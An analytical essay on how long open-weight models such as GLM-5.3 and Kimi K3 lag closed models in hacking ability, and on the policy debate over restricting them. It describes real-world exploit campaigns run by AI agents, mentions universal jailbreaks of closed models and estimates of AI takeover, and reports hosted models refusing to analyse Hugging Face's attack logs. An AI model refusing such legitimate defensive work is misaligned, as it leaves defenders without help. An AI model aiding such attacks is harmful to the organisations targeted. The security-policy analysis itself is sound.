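In mid-October, Barry also estimated the lag for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. He ranked GLM-5.3 first among open models on an index of hacking ability, at the level the closed frontier had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2, a clearly weaker model. The higher estimate for GLM-5.3 does not necessarily mean that open models fell further behind over the summer. The two organisations used different tests, and the closed frontier had jumped in April, so an open model could improve a great deal and still be as many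 months behind as before.

### The advance from GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

K3 was the first open model from another lab to match GLM-5.2 at hacking, and it beat GLM-5.2 on all three tests in the table. The wait was 41 days, the same as for general ability. GLM-5.3 matched K3 at hacking 29 days after K3's release. K3's wait for general ability is also 29 days, because it too ends with the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

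K3's developers had too little time after GLM-5.2 came out to use much from it. Z.AI probably used little from K3 in GLM-5.3 either, because it built GLM-5.3 from its own earlier model and announced it only 18 days after K3's weights became public.

Z.AI's cautious delay in publishing GLM-5.3's weights accounts for 11 of the 29 days in K3's advance. Without K3, GLM-5.3 would have been a bigger step beyond what people could already download, so Z.AI might have held the weights back longer. If Z.AI had waited the full two weeks, K3's advance would have been 32 days.

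Hardware changes both estimates. K3 has almost four times as many weights as GLM-5.2, so someone with a server just large enough for GLM-5.2 could not have switched to K3. GLM-5.3 would have fitted, but it comes from the same developer as GLM-5.2, so that user's estimate has to be based on a model from a third lab. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, mentions that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash was far ahead of K3 on a test of exploiting real flaws. V4.1-Flash was out by 23 October, so if it fits on the same server, the wait was at most 129 days. K3 gave this user no direct advance, and GLM-5.3 was the first of the two later models to increase the hacking ability available to them.

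People with modest aims gained less. On AISI's short tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro already matched Opus 4.5 in April, so an attacker who needed only that level of ability gained nothing from either release. DeepSeek's model was also cheaper, costing $0.28 per task compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5 on the tasks that both models always solved.

GLM-5.3 may have had a longer advance than either of them. It still led open models on Epoch AI's hacking index on 16 October, 52 days after its release, though V4.1-Flash may have matched or passed it on some tests before then.

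### Moonshot AI's filter

Moonshot AI removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and reinforcement learning tasks but kept general programming. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes the company as saying it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

To measure the effect of the cuts, Moonshot also trained a similar version without them. The results below are from the company's own test of finding and exploiting real flaws.

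| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The filter doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but K3.1 Pro still kept about five-sixths of the unfiltered version's improvement over K3. Much of a model's hacking ability is ordinary skill at reading code, using tools and staying on track through long tasks, and Moonshot wanted to keep all of that. Cognition had seen the same connection between coding and hacking when further training of K3, aimed mainly at coding, more than doubled its score on ExploitGym.

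These numbers understate the filter's effect on what anyone can obtain. V4.1-Flash was already open and scored higher than the released K3.1 Pro, so K3.1 Pro's step in hacking on this test was zero. The unfiltered version's step would have been 4.8 points. In general ability, K3.1 Pro scored 14 points more than GLM-5.3 on the Artificial Analysis index. One release can therefore greatly increase the general ability anyone can obtain without increasing a dangerous ability, at least until someone modifies the model.

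How long that lasts is uncertain. Filtering held up well in experiments that applied it from the start of pre-training, but K3.1 Pro was built on K3, which had presumably already learned about hacking. The filter could therefore only limit what the extra training added. A team with its own collection of security tasks could try to add the missing training back. I have seen no public result that gives the cost of doing so, and that cost would determine how useful the filter is against a well-funded attacker.

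If the "absolute frontier" includes closed models, the rule also allows an open release to raise the capability anyone can download to just below that of the best closed model. A stricter rule would compare the new model with the best open one. Either rule would bind only Moonshot, since DeepSeek and Z.AI had not promised to follow it.

### Whether an open model had matched Mythos Preview

Within weeks of GLM-5.2's release, SecureWorld's *Alert* ran a headline that the model had "just matched" Mythos at finding bugs. The independent test behind this claim covered only one type of flaw, in which a website lets users open records that belong to someone else. GLM-5.2 scored about 39% on a measure that combines missed flaws and false alarms. The result was useful to people who look for that flaw, but it was not evidence that GLM-5.2 could build exploits as Mythos Preview could.

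GLM-5.3 has a stronger claim to matching Mythos Preview. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws and show that they are real. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports scores of 83.1% for Mythos Preview and 66.6% for Opus 4.6. From 25 August, anyone could download a model that matched Mythos Preview by that measure.

GLM-5.3 is close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived", and gave GLM-5.3 as the example. Anthropic is one of the few organizations that can run both models on the same tests. Abdullahi (2026) makes a weaker claim in the headline *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, and "nears" is probably more accurate.

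Epoch AI's lag of six to seven months does not settle the matter, because the answer depends on the starting date. Counting back from the release of GLM-5.3's weights gives late January or February, before Mythos Preview was announced, while counting back from Epoch's publication gives a period between mid-March and mid-April, which includes the announcement.

The evidence that open models match the best closed ones is weakest for long attacks on networks. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The model also completed a second network, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10. The best published result for an open model on The Last Ones is K3's single success. GLM-5.3 might do better, but it completed 3 of 13 scenarios in Irregular's tests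 and was still behind the leading models. Moonshot AI says K3.1 Pro also remains behind the best closed models at exploiting flaws.

By 5 December 2026, no open model had been shown to match Mythos Preview across all three kinds of hacking. An open equivalent for finding flaws had taken 140 days to arrive. After 242 days, there was probably still no open model that could take over a network by itself as reliably as Mythos Preview did in AISI's simulation.

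## Small head start or lasting step: why the two views differ

People who see an open release as a lasting step stress that nobody can take the weights back, while those who see it as a small head start stress that rivals are close behind. Both points hold for GLM-5.3. Its weights will stay public, and another lab would probably have published a model as good at hacking within months. Writers on both sides say little about how long the public would otherwise have waited for the same capability.

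### The head-start view

In February 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues published the six-step framework for marginal risk, which is this view's main tool. According to Stanford HAI's summary, they thought people disagreed about open models largely because their claims were imprecise. They applied the framework to two threats. They found that open models added little risk from automated searches for software flaws, and that defenders could use AI too. They found considerable added risk from deepfakes made without the subject's consent, with no easy defence. They warned that low marginal risk in 2024 did not prove that later models would also add little risk. Their finding on software flaws predates models that can build exploits by themselves.

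The framework can show that a release adds nothing, but it doesn't estimate how soon a rival would have published.

In July 2024, NTIA used a similar test in a report for the Biden administration. It counted a risk as marginal only if open weights made it greater than closed models did, other technology did not pose it equally, and it went beyond the risk from weights already public. NTIA concluded that the government did not need to restrict open models for the time being, as Fortune (2024) reported. President Trump rescinded the order behind the report in January 2025, so the report now matters mainly as history. NTIA also conceded that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to publish another, and that the evidence needed to justify restrictions might appear only after dangerous models were released.

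Neither document argues that a rival would have published anyway. EleutherAI came closer when it defended its early releases, but it cited models that already existed rather than future open releases.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits a claim from a few weeks earlier that if the weights of Claude Mythos Preview had got out in April, the result would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". October then had so many serious software flaws that some people called it "Black October". Lambert still largely stood by the claim but was nervous about it, and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for what was coming.

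### The lasting-step view

Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued in 2023 that some highly capable models of the near future might be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. Their argument was not about openness in general. Seger has since said the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026).

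AISI writes that publishing a dangerous model's weights creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". That phrase describes how long people keep the model. On timing, AISI gives only the lag in hacking and does not estimate when another lab would have published an equivalent of GLM-5.2.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to GLM-5.3 in a post on 17 August 2026, eight days before the weights came out. He warned that open models with hacking skills at or near the best would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Darth Sahara (2026) says in *OpenAI призналась*, a Russian report on the same post, that Brockman expected the surge in threats soon. Accelerating a threat means bringing it forward, so Brockman's words fit a head start at least as well as a lasting step.

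Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic judged that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increased what malicious actors could do. They also wrote that Anthropic had expected this ability to spread to many models eventually, and had limited access to Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start. On timing, Anthropic and OpenAI are closer to Lambert than the public argument suggests. The two companies and Lambert differ mainly over how much damage a few months of earlier access can do.

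### The inputs behind the disagreement

The table uses results from the earlier cases to show how much each assumption can change the estimate.

| Assumption | Shorter wait | Longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, for DeepSeek-R1 | 44 days, if maths and programming are enough | 98 days, if the substitute must match R1 in science too |
| User, for GLM-5.2's hacking ability | 41 days, for someone who can run Kimi K3 | Up to 129 days, for someone whose server only just holds GLM-5.2 |
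| Independence of other labs, in an invented case | 2 months, if they can still learn from closed models | 4 months, if all of them lose access at once |
| Number of labs that withhold | 57 days on average, if one leading lab of 2026 does | About 2.4 years, if all do and the user has $1 million for training |

The threshold, the user and the links between labs each change the answer by a factor of two or three, but removing every lab's releases instead of one changes it by a factor of about fifteen. Lambert's example concerns a single model, while Özcan and colleagues propose release standards for developers in general, so their estimates could differ by years even if they agreed on all the facts.

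### How weeks add up to years

A release that can't be recalled can still have only a temporary effect. Suppose Z.AI had kept GLM-5.3 private and another lab had openly released an equally capable model 60 days later. The public would then have had the same capability permanently, so releasing GLM-5.3 would have provided it only 60 days sooner. This is the best objection to the view that a single release is a lasting step. It fails if no equivalent would have been released, or if someone used the extra 60 days to do lasting damage.

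The same reasoning fails when applied to all labs together. For example, three labs published models at least as good as GLM-5.2: Z.AI on day 0, Moonshot AI on day 41 and Alibaba on day 57. Suppose a user could not have obtained an equivalent any other way until day 800. If only Z.AI had withheld its model, this user would have waited 41 days. If only Moonshot AI or only Alibaba had done so, the user would have lost nothing, because GLM-5.2 was already out. If all three had withheld their models and nobody else had published one, the user would have waited 800 days.

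In general, let $t_1$ and $t_2$ be the dates of the first two equivalent releases, and $U$ the date when the user could manage without any open release. The delay is

$$t_2-t_1 \ \text{ if only the first lab withholds},\qquad U-t_1 \ \text{ if every lab does.}$$

The separate effects of the three labs add up to 41 days, but their joint effect is 800 days. The other 759 days would disappear only if more than one lab stopped publishing. "Someone else would have done it" can therefore be true of every developer at once. A lab can reasonably doubt that its own restraint would achieve much, but this is a poor reason for a government to reject a rule that binds all of them.

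The argument also assumes that a release doesn't change rivals' plans. If it prompts others to publish, as R1 may have done with gpt-oss, its effect is larger than the gap to the next model suggests.

Restraint could spread in the same way, but there is little evidence of that so far. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model after minimal evaluation, even if another company would consider it too dangerous. When Moonshot AI released its filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro, a DeepSeek model that was better at hacking was already public.

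### What defenders can do with the time

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. She advises using that time to build defences, because trying to stop the spread permanently is unlikely to work. If an open release has a lag of $L$ and an advance of $T$, keeping the model private lengthens the buffer from $L$ to $L+T$. Kimi K3 had a lag of 95 days and an advance of 29, so keeping it private would have lengthened the buffer to 124 days.

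The value of those 29 days depends on how fast defenders work. At the illustrative rates in Commey's model, giving defenders 57 days more than the 140 they had with Mythos Preview would raise their chance of being protected in time from 53% to 61%.

Recent attacks suggest that installing a fix often takes longer than writing one. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 used fixes that had not yet reached users to attack six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 of computing. A user could have lost files and saved passwords just by opening a web page. The attacker would still have had to get people to visit the page, which Lambert cites as an example of the many steps between a flaw and real harm.

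*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) reports an attack that reached real victims. On 31 August, one person used a cheap open-weight model to run a few hundred AI agents against print-management software with two flaws that had been public for four days. The agents broke into their first victim in under four hours. According to the security firm GreyNoise, they eventually compromised 395 organisations, half of them schools, across 48 countries.

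The attack happened within a week of GLM-5.3's release, but it is weak evidence against that release in particular. If several older open models could have done the same work, withholding any one model would have changed nothing, although the attacker probably needed some open model. The attack is stronger evidence against Lambert's remark, made before Black October, that there was little public sign of change.

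Installing fixes faster doesn't prevent attacks that begin before a fix is out. In October, attackers were trying to exploit two serious flaws in PHP, a language behind most websites, 12 hours before the fix was released. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose agents found a flaw from little more than a rumour about it. Maintainers who discuss a flaw in confidence before publishing a fix may therefore have less time than they think.

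A delay of a month or two has a lasting benefit only if defenders use it to make a permanent improvement. For example, a browser maker could shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, which would help against every later model. But a school that leaves its print server unpatched would face the same attack two months later.

Defenders also lose something from a delay. Hugging Face, for example, found that hosted models refused to analyse its attack logs. Hosted models can be misused too. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two leading closed models. These are ways round a model's safeguards that work on many kinds of request. But providers can repair their hosted models once jailbreaks are found.

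### An estimate of deaths from biological weapons

Where the potential harms are worst, even a few weeks' head start could do serious damage. A 2025 post on the forum LessWrong estimates that open models able to significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if no such model were open and the closed ones had good safeguards.

Most of that figure comes from a small chance of a very large disaster. The author assumes that COVID-19 killed 30 million people and that open models at this level would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points gives an average of 30,000 deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 requires an increase of about 0.33 points or deadlier pandemics. The author calls the estimate quite uncertain because it depends on how many people who are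 at least slightly competent would try such an attack. The estimate also applies only once models reach this level, and the laboratory trial with closed models from mid-2025 found no clear benefit to novices.

The estimate of 100,000 expected deaths a year is for all open models together. If the first model above the threshold came out 57 days before the next, its release would account for 57 days of the added risk, or about 16,000 expected deaths. The next lab's release would account for almost none, since the capability would already be public. A rule that kept every such model private would prevent all 100,000 expected deaths each year for as long as it held.

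The author nevertheless thinks publishing these models would probably do more good than harm, because open weights let researchers outside the companies study AI safety and make the public more aware of what AI can do. The author puts the chance that AI systems take control from humans at roughly 30%, and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of people through takeover and other causes, or 1.6 billion of the world's eight billion. The benefit of a year of open models would then equal the harm if it reduced those expected deaths by one part in 16,000. Someone who thinks a takeover is very unlikely, or that open weights do little to prevent one, should reach the opposite conclusion.

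One commenter objected that safety researchers had barely used the full-size DeepSeek models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If that is still true, labs could withhold their largest models and preserve most of the benefit to safety research. The author agreed that the benefit is uncertain and did not intend to campaign for open-weight releases. The author expects open weights to become harmful on balance once models can speed up AI research by about half, or keep themselves running and spread without human help.

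### The US debate over a ban

Moonshot AI's launch of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 set off a debate in Washington about restricting Chinese open models. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that officials considered sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on US cloud companies' business with the developers. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, objected that the leading closed labs wanted the government to eliminate their open competitors, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026).

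On 24 July, Nvidia and 24 other companies published a letter against restrictions. None of them sold access to a closed frontier model (James, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, 2026). OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed later, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Anthropic did not sign. Its head, Dario Amodei, wrote on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban, and he called for mandatory safety tests of all models, open and closed (*Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models*, 2026).

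The White House then backed off, leaving open models out of its plan for voluntary testing in early August, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. But about a week later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) reported that officials were preparing to include them. The government finalised the plan that month without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not check whether it covered open models. Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had debated a ban and declined it. That was slightly premature, because on 28 August the White House was still considering a ban on Chinese models, according to Hess (2026) in *US still pinning down AI approach*.

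*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by 15 October the US government had neither banned these models nor put any Chinese open-model developer on its trade blacklist over distillation, and was relying on narrower measures such as limits on what public bodies could buy.

An American ban would have been very different from every lab stopping publication, because Chinese labs could have kept releasing weights and criminals would have kept downloading them. The ban would probably have restricted mainly law-abiding companies, including defenders. Restrictions on cloud companies might have done more, because few people can run a model of K3's size on their own machines. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise argues that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

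Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States should build its own safer open models. More American releases would shorten the head start each Chinese release gives, because a substitute would arrive sooner. They would not lower the level of AI that anyone can obtain, and would raise it if the American models were better than the Chinese ones.
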